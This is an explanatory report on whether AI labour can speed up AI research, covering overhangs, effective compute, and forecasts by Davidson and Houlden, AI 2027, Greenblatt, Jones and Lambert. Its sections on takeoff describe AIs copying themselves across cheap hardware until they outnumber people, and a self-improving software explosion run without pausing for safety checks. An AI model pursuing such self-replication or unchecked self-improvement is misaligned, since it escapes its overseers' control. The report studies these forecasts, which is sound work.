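# How Far AI Labour Can Speed Up AI Progress, and How Much Recent Progress Came from Unused Potential

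## What drives AI progress, and what an overhang is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each new model takes a vast number of specialised chips, a great deal of data and the labour of many engineers and researchers. AI systems now do a growing share of that labour, as Anthropic reports in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Researchers disagree about whether this will speed up AI progress a little or enormously. They also disagree about how much past progress came from new discoveries and how much came from chips, methods and ideas that companies already had but were neglecting. Forecasters call this neglected potential an overhang, and using it can yield very fast progress, but only once.

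### What goes into a better model

Companies train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Researchers usually score this stage by pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to how well it did. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that RL teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Both stages use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that the chips perform, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations).

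More training compute generally makes a better model even if nothing else changes. Better software also improves models without more compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, measures this software progress by the compute it saves. If better algorithms or data let a company match last year's capability with a third of last year's compute, software has become three times as efficient. Epoch AI's two examples of software progress are the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the first "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer.

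This way of measuring leads straight to a quantity that most of the forecasting literature relies on:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain from software

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, using software six times as efficient as last year's. Its effective compute, in last year's terms, is 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Sixfold is a realistic gain, since Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If the company also triples the size of its training run, effective compute rises to 18 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the two factors multiply, a company can reach the same effective compute by buying chips or by improving software, and someone who sees only the finished model cannot tell which it did.

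The formula simplifies by treating the efficiency gain as the same for small and large training runs, though some methods only help in large runs. It also works poorly for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a big one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the compute. The formula would count that as a gain of thirty times or more. But someone had to train the teacher first, and distillation does not let a company with a fixed maximum budget build a more capable model than it could before.

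Better data can count as either software progress or spending. Epoch AI counts it as software, and suspects that data explains much of what people have been calling "algorithmic" progress. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice tasks that models attempt in RL. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* instead attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to algorithmic progress, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. A sensible division is to count a new way of filtering web text as software progress, and paying more for the same sort of practice task as spending.

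According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms account for a large part of the recent jump in AI capabilities, and that models can now reach higher capability with the same compute or less (*AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

### Where software progress comes from

One input to software progress is research labour, by people or by AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work behind a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, watching over training runs) and research, which includes working out what is worth trying. An AI system that is excellent at engineering but mediocre at research therefore speeds up only some of the labour.

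The less obvious input is experiment compute, the computing power that goes into testing ideas. Researchers have to run a new training method to learn whether it is better, and small tests can mislead them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. The reverse also happens. Training a model to reason at length would plausibly have been a waste of time on a system as weak as GPT-2, from 2019, but it matters a great deal for large models, and finding that out required paying for a large run.

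Labour and experiment compute need each other. In the words of Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, compute without researchers "has nothing worth running", and researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli borrows a simple formula for this from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

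Doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and doubling experiment compute alone multiplies it by about 1.37. The exponents are rough guesses and Tadepalli does not rely on them, but the form of the formula matters because it means that a company whose researchers become twice as productive, with the same chips, should expect much less than twice the progress.

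Money spent on chips buys progress by two routes. It pays for larger training runs, and it pays for the experiments that make software better. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) include the second route in their forecasting model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, where investment in compute also leads to algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out runaway software progress on a fixed stock of chips. They also point out that compute and the length of task that AI systems could complete both grew steadily between 2019 and 2025, so we can learn little from the data about what would happen if compute stopped growing.

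### Where the word "overhang" comes from

The term is older than the book that made it well known. In October 2010, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a talk on what they called a software-limited singularity, "singularity" then being the usual word for runaway growth in machine intelligence. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) argues that if hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its builders can afford. They would have little left to run extra copies, and any intelligence explosion that followed could go no faster than the supply of hardware grew.

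If software is the obstacle, chips keep getting cheaper for years while researchers look for the missing insight. By the time they find it, the hardware is far better than a single human-level AI requires. Progress is then sudden, because this "hardware overhang" lets them run many copies, or faster and bigger versions. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that an early singularity would be gradual and a late one sudden, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late, gradual one. They found some support for the software view in the historical record. Between 1970 and 2010, computing hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

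Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, tell the same story under the name "computing overhang", with AIs copying themselves across cheap hardware until they outnumber people. In the same year the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which placed the idea inside a general account of "takeoff", the passage from human-level AI to something far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives Bostrom's equation:

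rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An overhang lowers recalcitrance. If a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, or if an AI that has just learned to read can quickly read the whole internet (a content overhang), improvement is easy for a while. AI systems that do research add optimization power. Bostrom expected both to happen around the same time, which is one reason the takeoff he described could be so fast.

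Readers soon objected. One commenter in the reading group asked why anyone would build a human-level AI able to read at great speed that had not already read most of the internet on its way to that level. The commenter expected developers to use every easy source of improvement as they went along. This was a good prediction about text, since companies trained language models on web pages long before those models could do a researcher's job. Another commenter in *Superintelligence 6* thought that hardware and content overhangs had both probably been used up, and were "anyway one-off events". The present dispute depends on this one-off property, because a stock of unused potential can raise the level of AI capability but does not by itself speed up progress after it has run out.

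AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) gives the definition that forecasters most often repeat: a situation in which large quantities of computing hardware can switch to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists. It contrasts this with the software arriving while hardware is still expensive, so that the first powerful AI systems are expensive and stay rare. *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, instead defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Under this second definition, the chips may already be running AI, but with inefficient methods.

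By 2023 the term was causing enough confusion that a LessWrong post, *Taboo “compute overhang”*, urged people to drop it or define it every time. The post reports that friends gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant. The most popular was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post considers this definition useless unless it specifies how good the methods are, because with arbitrarily good methods very little hardware would be enough. As a standard meaning, it suggests that an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up. Commenters added other meanings, and one wanted to separate overhang before human-level AI from overhang after it. In the first case, a new algorithm arrives while training runs are still well below the largest size anyone could manage. In the second, the first human-level AI uses its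 compute badly, and better software soon gets much more intelligence out of the same amount.

The confusion matters because people have based policy arguments on the term. Some who worry about the dangers of AI used to argue for building it as fast as possible, so that the smartest systems would always need most of the world's chips and no single breakthrough could suddenly allow thousands of them to run. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from If Anyone Builds It, calls this suicidal, arguing that nobody is close to knowing how to make such systems safe. This dispute is about idle chips and doesn't apply to an overhang of neglected methods, which racing might or might not use up.

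### Hardware, algorithms and elicitation

In each of these meanings, an overhang is a stock that somebody can use up quickly, and only once. It helps to sort these stocks by what they contain.

A hardware overhang consists of chips that a company could redirect to AI or buy at short notice. A company that had always spent cautiously on training might put five times as much compute into its next model and get a much better one without learning anything new. It could not easily do this again, because once the spare chips are all in use, further growth has to wait for more factories, power stations and investment.

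An algorithmic overhang consists of methods that people already know but have not yet combined or tried at full size. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes any given piece of text, might make a training run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. Most of the method's value would then go unused until somebody trained a large enough model.

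The line between a discovery and an overhang can be blurry. Until 2022, developers split their training compute between model size and training data according to a rule called Kaplan scaling. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes that rule as a mistake, which the field corrected only when it switched to "Chinchilla" scaling. The new ratio gave better performance for the same compute. The switch can be counted as a discovery, because researchers had to run experiments to find the ratio, or as an overhang, because the chips, the data and the Transformer already existed, developers were using them slightly wrong, and the gain from correcting that mistake could come only once. Anyone who attributes recent progress to research or to an overhang has to decide how to count cases like this, and there are probably many of them. Some writers treat the recent growth of reinforcement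 learning as another.

An elicitation overhang consists of abilities that a trained model already has but does not show until someone prompts it better, gives it tools or adds a little more training. Evidence on the size of this overhang is limited. Epoch AI lists a rough 2023 estimate by Davidson and colleagues that individual improvements made after pretraining were usually equivalent to a 5-fold to 30-fold increase in training compute. It also lists a gain of roughly tenfold from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. If figures of that size are roughly right, a model can perform well below its potential for months, then seem to improve suddenly when someone finds the right way to use it.

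### A one-time gain against a lasting speedup

Suppose AI normally improves by 1 unit a year, on whatever scale one likes. In one possible world, developers find an overhang worth 1 unit and use all of it within a year. In another there is no overhang, but AI labour makes the whole process of research and development run twice as fast from now on. The totals go like this:

| End of year | Normal progress | Overhang used in year 1 | Progress twice as fast |
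|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

With the overhang, AI gets one year ahead of schedule and stays one year ahead. With the lasting speedup, it is one year ahead after the first year, two after the second and four after the fourth. The two cases look the same at the end of year 1, so an observer who knows only that progress has doubled has no reason to prefer either explanation.

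In symbols, an overhang of size H gives a constant lead of H units, while a progress multiplier of m (the pace with AI labour divided by the pace without it) gives a lead of (m − 1) × t after t years. The leads are equal when t = H / (m − 1). With an overhang of 1 unit, that takes one year for a multiplier of 2 and five years for a multiplier of 1.2. A one-time gain can therefore obscure a modest speedup of research for years.

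Waiting a second year separates the two causes only if the overhang runs out in the first. If developers instead use up a stock of 3 units evenly over three years, the result looks just like a doubling of the pace until the fourth year. Each cause can also contribute to the other. AI labour may let a company work through a backlog of untried ideas, in which case the speedup is real but fades as the backlog empties. Or a one-time gain may produce a model good enough to speed up research permanently. The totals alone are therefore rarely enough to tell the causes apart, and one has to look at what the progress consisted of.

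Something close to year 1 of the table happened in 2026, when Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company appeared to have made as much progress in two months as normally takes half a year, as measured by an index that combines many AI tests into one score. This could be a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four explanations, all of which fit this single data point. Anthropic had been behind on that index and may just have caught up. It may have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring forward future capabilities at a rate it could not sustain; the new model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. Models may be learning general skills that make each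 further gain on such tests easier. Or AI may have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they now progress three times as fast, which Todd doubts.

### Spending more

A third cause of fast progress is higher spending by a company, which is easy to confuse with the other two. The large training run on Todd's list is an example. Suppose that of the normal 1 unit of progress a year, 0.7 comes from software and 0.3 from larger training runs and more data. A company that doubles the contribution from training runs and data gets 1.3 units without any improvement in its research. If it does so for a single year, the result resembles an overhang. If it can fund this every year, the result resembles a lasting acceleration of research, but AI labour didn't cause it and the pace will fall back when investors stop providing the money.

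Spending also affects the software term, because it buys compute for experiments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI was responsible for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research and development. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for experiments, since each researcher can use more of it. Once he allows for that extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. Even if AI labour prompted the purchase, the distinction matters because a company that could not get the extra chips would not get that part of the speedup. Checking how much the extra compute contributed requires figures on how companies divide their chips between experiments, training and customers. Anthropic has proposed compute allocation as one of three measures that would let the public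 follow the pace of AI development, and has released a first snapshot of its own.

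## The view that automated research could compress years of progress into one

Some forecasters expect that after full automation, when AI systems can do all the research work of an AI company, AI labour will matter far more than extra spending or any overhang. Those systems would improve AI software, the improved systems would do better research, and this loop could produce several years of progress in one year on a fixed stock of chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

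### Why automated researchers might outdo a larger staff

Once a company has trained an AI system that can do a good researcher's job, it can run as many copies as its chips allow, whereas it has to find and hire each additional human researcher. Davidson and Houlden (2025) give a rough calculation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They assume that a company runs its research AIs on chips that perform 10^21 operations a second, that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15, and that the AI gets as much research out of each operation as a brain does. The company could then run the equivalent of a million human researchers, or 1,000 for each employee if it employs 1,000 people.

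The company can also use some of this capacity to make each copy think faster, which helps more than adding copies. Thirty people cannot finish a year-long project in twelve days, because much of the work has to happen in order and they would duplicate each other's efforts. One researcher who thinks 30 times as fast comes closer, though the experiments still take time to run. Davidson and Houlden estimate the difference with a formula like Tadepalli's, in which labour and experiment compute count equally. Software progress becomes 2.8 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers, and 5.5 times as fast if every researcher instead thinks 30 times as fast. Doing both, with no extra chips, makes it about 15 times as fast.

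AI labour could also speed up research by raising the average level of skill. A human staff has a few outstanding researchers and many ordinary ones, but every copy of an AI system can be as good as the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, compared with everyone being as good as its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times.

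Much of that gap comes from research taste, the ability to choose the right experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety, Eli Lifland says his current model estimates that unlimited coding labour with today's taste would make research perhaps 15 times as fast. The speedup is limited because a company that can code anything instantly still has to wait for its chips to run experiments. Better taste eases that limit, since a researcher with five times better taste gets, by Lifland's definition, five times as much out of the same experiment compute.

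Kokotajlo and Lifland use this point to answer a common objection based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. The objection is that if AI cannot speed up a task that takes a tenth of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast. They reply that this limit holds only if researchers keep running the same experiments. Even if carrying out experiments takes half of all research time and AI does nothing to shorten it, AI could more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments.

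Finally, the AI staff keeps improving. Each gain in software lets the company run more copies on the same chips, run them faster or train more capable ones, which then look for the next gain. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on whether AI improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the most important number for judging this is the rate at which AI systems acquire research taste as they become more capable in general. He adds that essentially nobody has studied it, at least in public.

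### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. That multiplies the company's research labour by 900. They then simulate what happens if the company gets no more chips and never pauses to check that its systems are safe or to let its human staff catch up. The result depends mainly on three numbers.

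The first is the initial speed-up, or how much faster software progress is than in 2020–2024 when the AI researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Most of their sources suggest higher figures. In one survey, five AI researchers' answers implied a speed-up of about 10 times when they were asked directly and 28 times when they were asked about each source of speed separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

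The second is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. After the initial jump, progress keeps getting faster if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, which makes acceleration somewhat more likely than not.

The third is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's learning up to the age of 30 takes the equivalent of 10^24 operations. If the first AI capable of full automation takes 10^28 operations to train, software could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. Human learning is itself probably far from the best possible. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, which is far too few by the Chinchilla rule, and even an expert in machine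 learning spends most of those years on other things. Davidson and Houlden add up factors like these, reduce the total because some may overlap, and estimate that software could improve by another 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at recent rates. They admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork and call it a massive remaining uncertainty. The gains would also be much bigger than any on record.

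The simulation works one doubling of software at a time. They assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so an initial speed-up of 8 brings the first doubling down to about eleven days. After that, a simple rule applies:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up progress, and its median is 0.3. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. But r falls a little with every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limits of software. At the median values, r drops below 1 after eight doublings and progress begins to slow. Even so, the first 24 doublings take only about ten months, compared with six years at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden count them as three years of overall AI progress, because they assume that software accounted for only half of recent progress and compute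 for the rest.

They ran the simulation many times with parameter values drawn at random from their ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of overall progress fitted into one year, and in about 40% the same amount fitted into four months. In about 20%, at least ten years of progress fitted into one year.

The initial jump in speed accounts for most of the progress in the middle of this range. If software progress stayed at 8 times its old pace for a year, it would produce eight years of software progress, or four years of overall progress. The self-improving loop only has to stop it from slowing down too soon. Fitting ten years of progress into one requires much more, since the limits must be very far away and r must stay high until software gets close to them. They think thirty years in one would take a change of paradigm.

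Three years of progress would be a large advance. It took about three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, to the first ChatGPT, and about three more to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The compressed progress would start from AI systems that already match human experts at AI research. Davidson and Houlden, drawing on estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, suggest that six years of progress might turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million far more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

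One weakness of the simulation is that it goes from ordinary research to full automation in a single step. If AI systems speed up research gradually beforehand, they will use up some of the easy gains before the explosion is supposed to start. Davidson and Houlden therefore tried a version in which the speed-up builds over five years. The estimated chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed, and the chance of fitting ten years into one rose to about a third. They attribute the rise to this version's more generous values for r and for the distance to the limits, so the result does little to resolve the concern about easy gains. They describe their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation in which at most one significant figure should be taken seriously.

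### How AI 2027 assigned its multipliers

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast this stretch by a different method. They set out four milestones and asked how long a human staff, with a fixed supply of chips and no help from AI, would need to get from each one to the next. They then gave each milestone a progress multiplier, which in their forecast covers software progress only. If humans would need three years and AI makes them five times as fast, the step takes three fifths of a year. In practice they let the multiplier rise during each step, which shortens it further. Their medians were:

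| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Years to next milestone, humans only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Match the best human coder, at 30 times the speed and in 30 times the numbers | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Match the best human researcher, at the same speed and in the same numbers | 25 | 19 | 4 months |
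| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 | 95 | 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | Far exceed the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | – |

To get the multiplier of 5, they supposed that a superhuman coder would make writing code about 100 times as fast, and then asked how much this would help when experiments still take time to run. New code would always be ready, so the company could use all its chips for its most valuable project. They guessed that this would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast. Running smaller experiments might multiply the speed by another 1.2 to 2, as might catching bugs before they spoil a run. More elaborate experiments would help a little. Copies of one system might share the same blind spots, which would reduce the gain. The product came to 5.8, which they lowered to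 5.

The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. This seemed too high to them, so they relied on surveys instead. If researchers think 30 times as fast, each hour of thought gets only a thirtieth of the experiment compute. From informal polls, they estimated that this would reduce progress per hour of thought to 22% of its former rate, making overall progress about 7 times as fast. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because copies lack variety, which gave 26. A separate survey gave 24, and they settled on 25.

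The two highest multipliers are supported by much less evidence. In the poll of eight friends, the median answer was that research taste alone would make a company of top researchers 3.25 times as productive as a company of median ones. The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two more such steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. A further factor of 8 gives 2,000. This calculation takes eight people's estimate of a difference between human researchers and extends it well beyond the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that ability shows no sign of levelling off among the best human researchers, so there is probably plenty of room above them. But they compare estimating how much room there is to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets. Their 80% range for how long the last step would take humans working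 alone is 2.4 years to a million years.

By a rough conversion, Davidson and Houlden give about a 20% chance to an explosion faster than AI 2027's median. The AI 2027 team has also become more cautious since then. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a rebuilt version of the forecast, has a slower median but still gives a 38% chance that getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence will be as fast as the old median of about a year. In the new median case, improvements in research taste alone are not enough to keep progress accelerating. According to the post, only some of the model's values are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Lifland told AXRP that his median for getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence is now two years, with a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more.

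Lifland also said that in the original work, the team had wrongly assumed that if AI makes researchers twice as productive, software progress stays twice as fast permanently. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the speedup shrinks over time. The mistake affected the forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive. The steps in the table avoid it because they compare humans and AI systems facing the same problems at the same stage.

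### Greenblatt's case that AI research is easy to train on

All of these forecasts assume that AI systems can become excellent researchers. Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defended this assumption in an August 2026 debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ryan Greenblatt*). His median forecast is that full automation, which he expects around 2031, would bring four or five years of AI progress in one year.

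Greenblatt thinks that with no new chips, five years of overall progress would take about eight years' worth of software progress. As an illustration, he uses GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which took a little less than a thousandth of the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos 5. He estimates that with GPT-3's compute and today's methods, a company could build a model moderately better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best model of three years ago. Six years of better software would thus account for roughly half the progress since GPT-3, and extra compute for the rest. His eight-year figure is very rough, but it is a little more optimistic than Davidson and Houlden's assumption that five years of overall progress would need ten years of software progress.

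Greenblatt expects AI to get through that much research because much of it is easy to check. In one popular exercise, for example, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed pretraining loss as fast as possible, and may change anything about the design or training method. A company can give an AI system thousands of tasks like this, each needing only a few chips, and use reinforcement learning to reward whatever works. Other tasks can include training image classifiers or making small adjustments to larger models. The company can also train the AI on its real work, because a new training method that succeeds in a real experiment is a good example to learn from.

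AI can go far in mathematics when it can check its answers, and Greenblatt thinks AI research suits it even better in some ways. Someone trying to halve the time needed to reach a certain loss can see when they are halfway there, while a mathematician often cannot tell whether a proof is nearly finished. Improvements in AI research also tend to add up, so an AI can collect many small ones without waiting for one great insight.

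Patel doubted that an AI would learn to invent new ways of thinking from small, measurable tasks. AI had settled specific conjectures but had not produced anything like group theory, and some advances in AI research, such as scaling laws, were conceptual too. Greenblatt replied that AI research is shallow compared with mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws in a few minutes. He thinks the usual obstacle for researchers is getting many small details right. In his view, reinforcement learning, done well and at a larger scale, could probably have taught even GPT-3 to reason about mathematics to an interesting degree. If he is right, the method could have worked years before anyone made it work, which also fits the opposing view that much recent progress came from an overhang. Patel suggested that by 2030 the easy ideas would be gone and AI research would become more like mathematics.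 Greenblatt conceded that this could be right.

His argument depends on transfer, the carrying over of skills learned on small, checkable tasks to the rest of the job. He expects transfer to be "pretty good, but not amazing". He said AI systems can already match mediocre researchers, but that mediocre researchers are not much help. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests how uneven progress may be. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time at programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades, if the results are cheap and easy to check and the work needs little original thinking. This supports Greenblatt on the checkable parts of research but leaves open how quickly AI will master the rest.

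Greenblatt told the Dwarkesh Podcast that decisions about very large experiments are probably the hardest part to check. A company gets only a few attempts at a training run near the limit of what it can afford, so an AI has few chances to learn which methods to include, which settings to use or which smaller tests to run first. People find these decisions difficult too. Greenblatt mentioned GPT-4.5, a big and expensive model that people at OpenAI reportedly considered a disappointment.

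Greenblatt sees some ways around the problem. A company could make its largest runs smaller, accepting a weaker model at first in exchange for more attempts. It could also plant subtle bugs in training code and reward an AI for finding them, since hidden bugs are one reason large runs fail and most of them show up at a smaller scale. Neither method directly teaches an AI to judge well when small experiments give unclear evidence, which is the skill he said AI systems might struggle with most.

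In August, Patel also suspected that progress would depend on a supply of data from human experts. Three months later he had largely changed his mind, which he attributes to a series of debates on the question and to AI's progress in subjects where it can check its answers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects automated research to compress so much progress into one year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

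## The view that bottlenecks will keep the speedup modest

Many people who doubt a software intelligence explosion is coming accept that AI will soon do most of the engineering at AI companies. They argue that if some other tasks still take as long as they always did, those tasks will come to fill most of the time, and AI progress will speed up far less than the engineering does.

### What happens when only some tasks get faster

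Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work instantaneous but does nothing for the other 20. The project now takes 20 days, so research goes five times as fast. It can't go any faster than that, however good AI becomes at the work it already does. More generally, if AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, then

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 80% of the work 10 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI makes that 80% 100 times as fast, the project still goes only 4.8 times as fast. So engineers at a company where coding was 80% of the work could truthfully report that AI had made coding 10 times as fast, even though research overall was less than four times as fast.

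The limit rises quickly, though, if AI takes over more of the work. If only one day of the project stays as it was, the limit is 100. The view therefore holds only if some tasks stay slow for years, either because AI remains bad at them or because they involve waiting, as experiments do. A list of things that AI can't do yet is not enough to show this. The law also assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of tasks, which is why Kokotajlo and Lifland think better-chosen experiments could get around it.

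### Jones's model of AI in research

The economist Benjamin Jones builds a more general model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In the model, a company or laboratory spends a fixed budget on people and machines, and divides its research into many tasks. How much AI helps depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive the machines are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are, meaning how much the worst-performed tasks hold back the rest.

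A single number, θ, represents the strength of the bottlenecks:

pace of progress ∝ (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output at each task. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI makes one of them a million times as productive. If θ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average, and progress becomes about 500,000 times as fast. If θ is −1, it gives a harmonic average, as in Amdahl's law, and progress becomes just under twice as fast.

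Jones takes −1 as his main case. He also assumes that machines now do half of all research tasks and take a third of the budget, a share that roughly matches American and international figures for non-labour spending. If those machines became infinitely productive and people went on doing everything else, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. The machines' tasks would no longer slow research down, which would make it 1.5 times as fast, and the money saved on machines would pay for 1.5 times as much human labour. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, because the rest need microscopes or particle accelerators, the maximum speedup falls to 1.44 times.

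Automating the human tasks as well makes a much bigger difference. With the same assumptions, Jones's formula gives these speedups:

| Share of today's human tasks automated | Machines as productive as now | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |

Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written about. If θ is −1, even an unlimited supply of geniuses could not make progress ten times as fast unless they could do at least half of what human researchers now do.

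The high figures in the last column are probably too generous. Reaching 225 requires research to become 15 times as fast because the automated tasks take no time, and 15 times as fast again because the whole budget goes to the few remaining human tasks. But putting 15 times as many people on a task rarely gets it done 15 times as fast. The figures also describe the pace just after AI improves, and the pace may fall later if new ideas get harder to find.

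The results depend heavily on θ, and the evidence for it is indirect. Jones cites a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below zero in every field and about −1 in the typical one. But the study compared teams of different people, not research done with better or worse machines. Jones also cites historical examples. A computer can run a regression in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists don't understand the economy thousands of times faster than they used to. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, made one step in drug design vastly faster but did little to speed up the whole process.

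Jones makes an exception for fields where thinking is nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics and software design. He accepts that a superintelligence could multiply progress in them enormously. Because AI research is partly a field of this kind, his model doesn't by itself predict a modest speedup for it, although researchers also need chips and time to run experiments. The share of tasks that AI performs is also changing quickly. Jones's example is PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. In 2025 the best system completed 21% of the tasks. Patel cites a different measure, Anthropic's report that its Claude models led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

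A modest speedup could still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be about 50 times as high after 150 years.

### Lambert's three brakes

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, bases his case on how AI companies work day to day. He first made it in *State of play of AI progress* (April 2025), a reply to AI 2027. He developed it in *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), where he agrees that AI is helping to improve itself but expects friction to cancel a growing share of the gain. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential.

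Part of the friction is that AI automates research best when there is a single number to improve. AI agents can already lower a small model's loss by trial and error, but a model with lower loss is not always more useful, and a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. When he worked on a model called Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach it to follow instructions also made it better at mathematics and reasoning. He says this was a lucky find that researchers could not have reached by steadily improving a score. However, AI might make such finds more often, since thousands of agents can try far more datasets than a human team can.

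Lambert also expects each additional agent to help less than the last. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, and a few people can make good use of 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Having another AI manage the agents may not help much, because similar models tend to come up with similar ideas.

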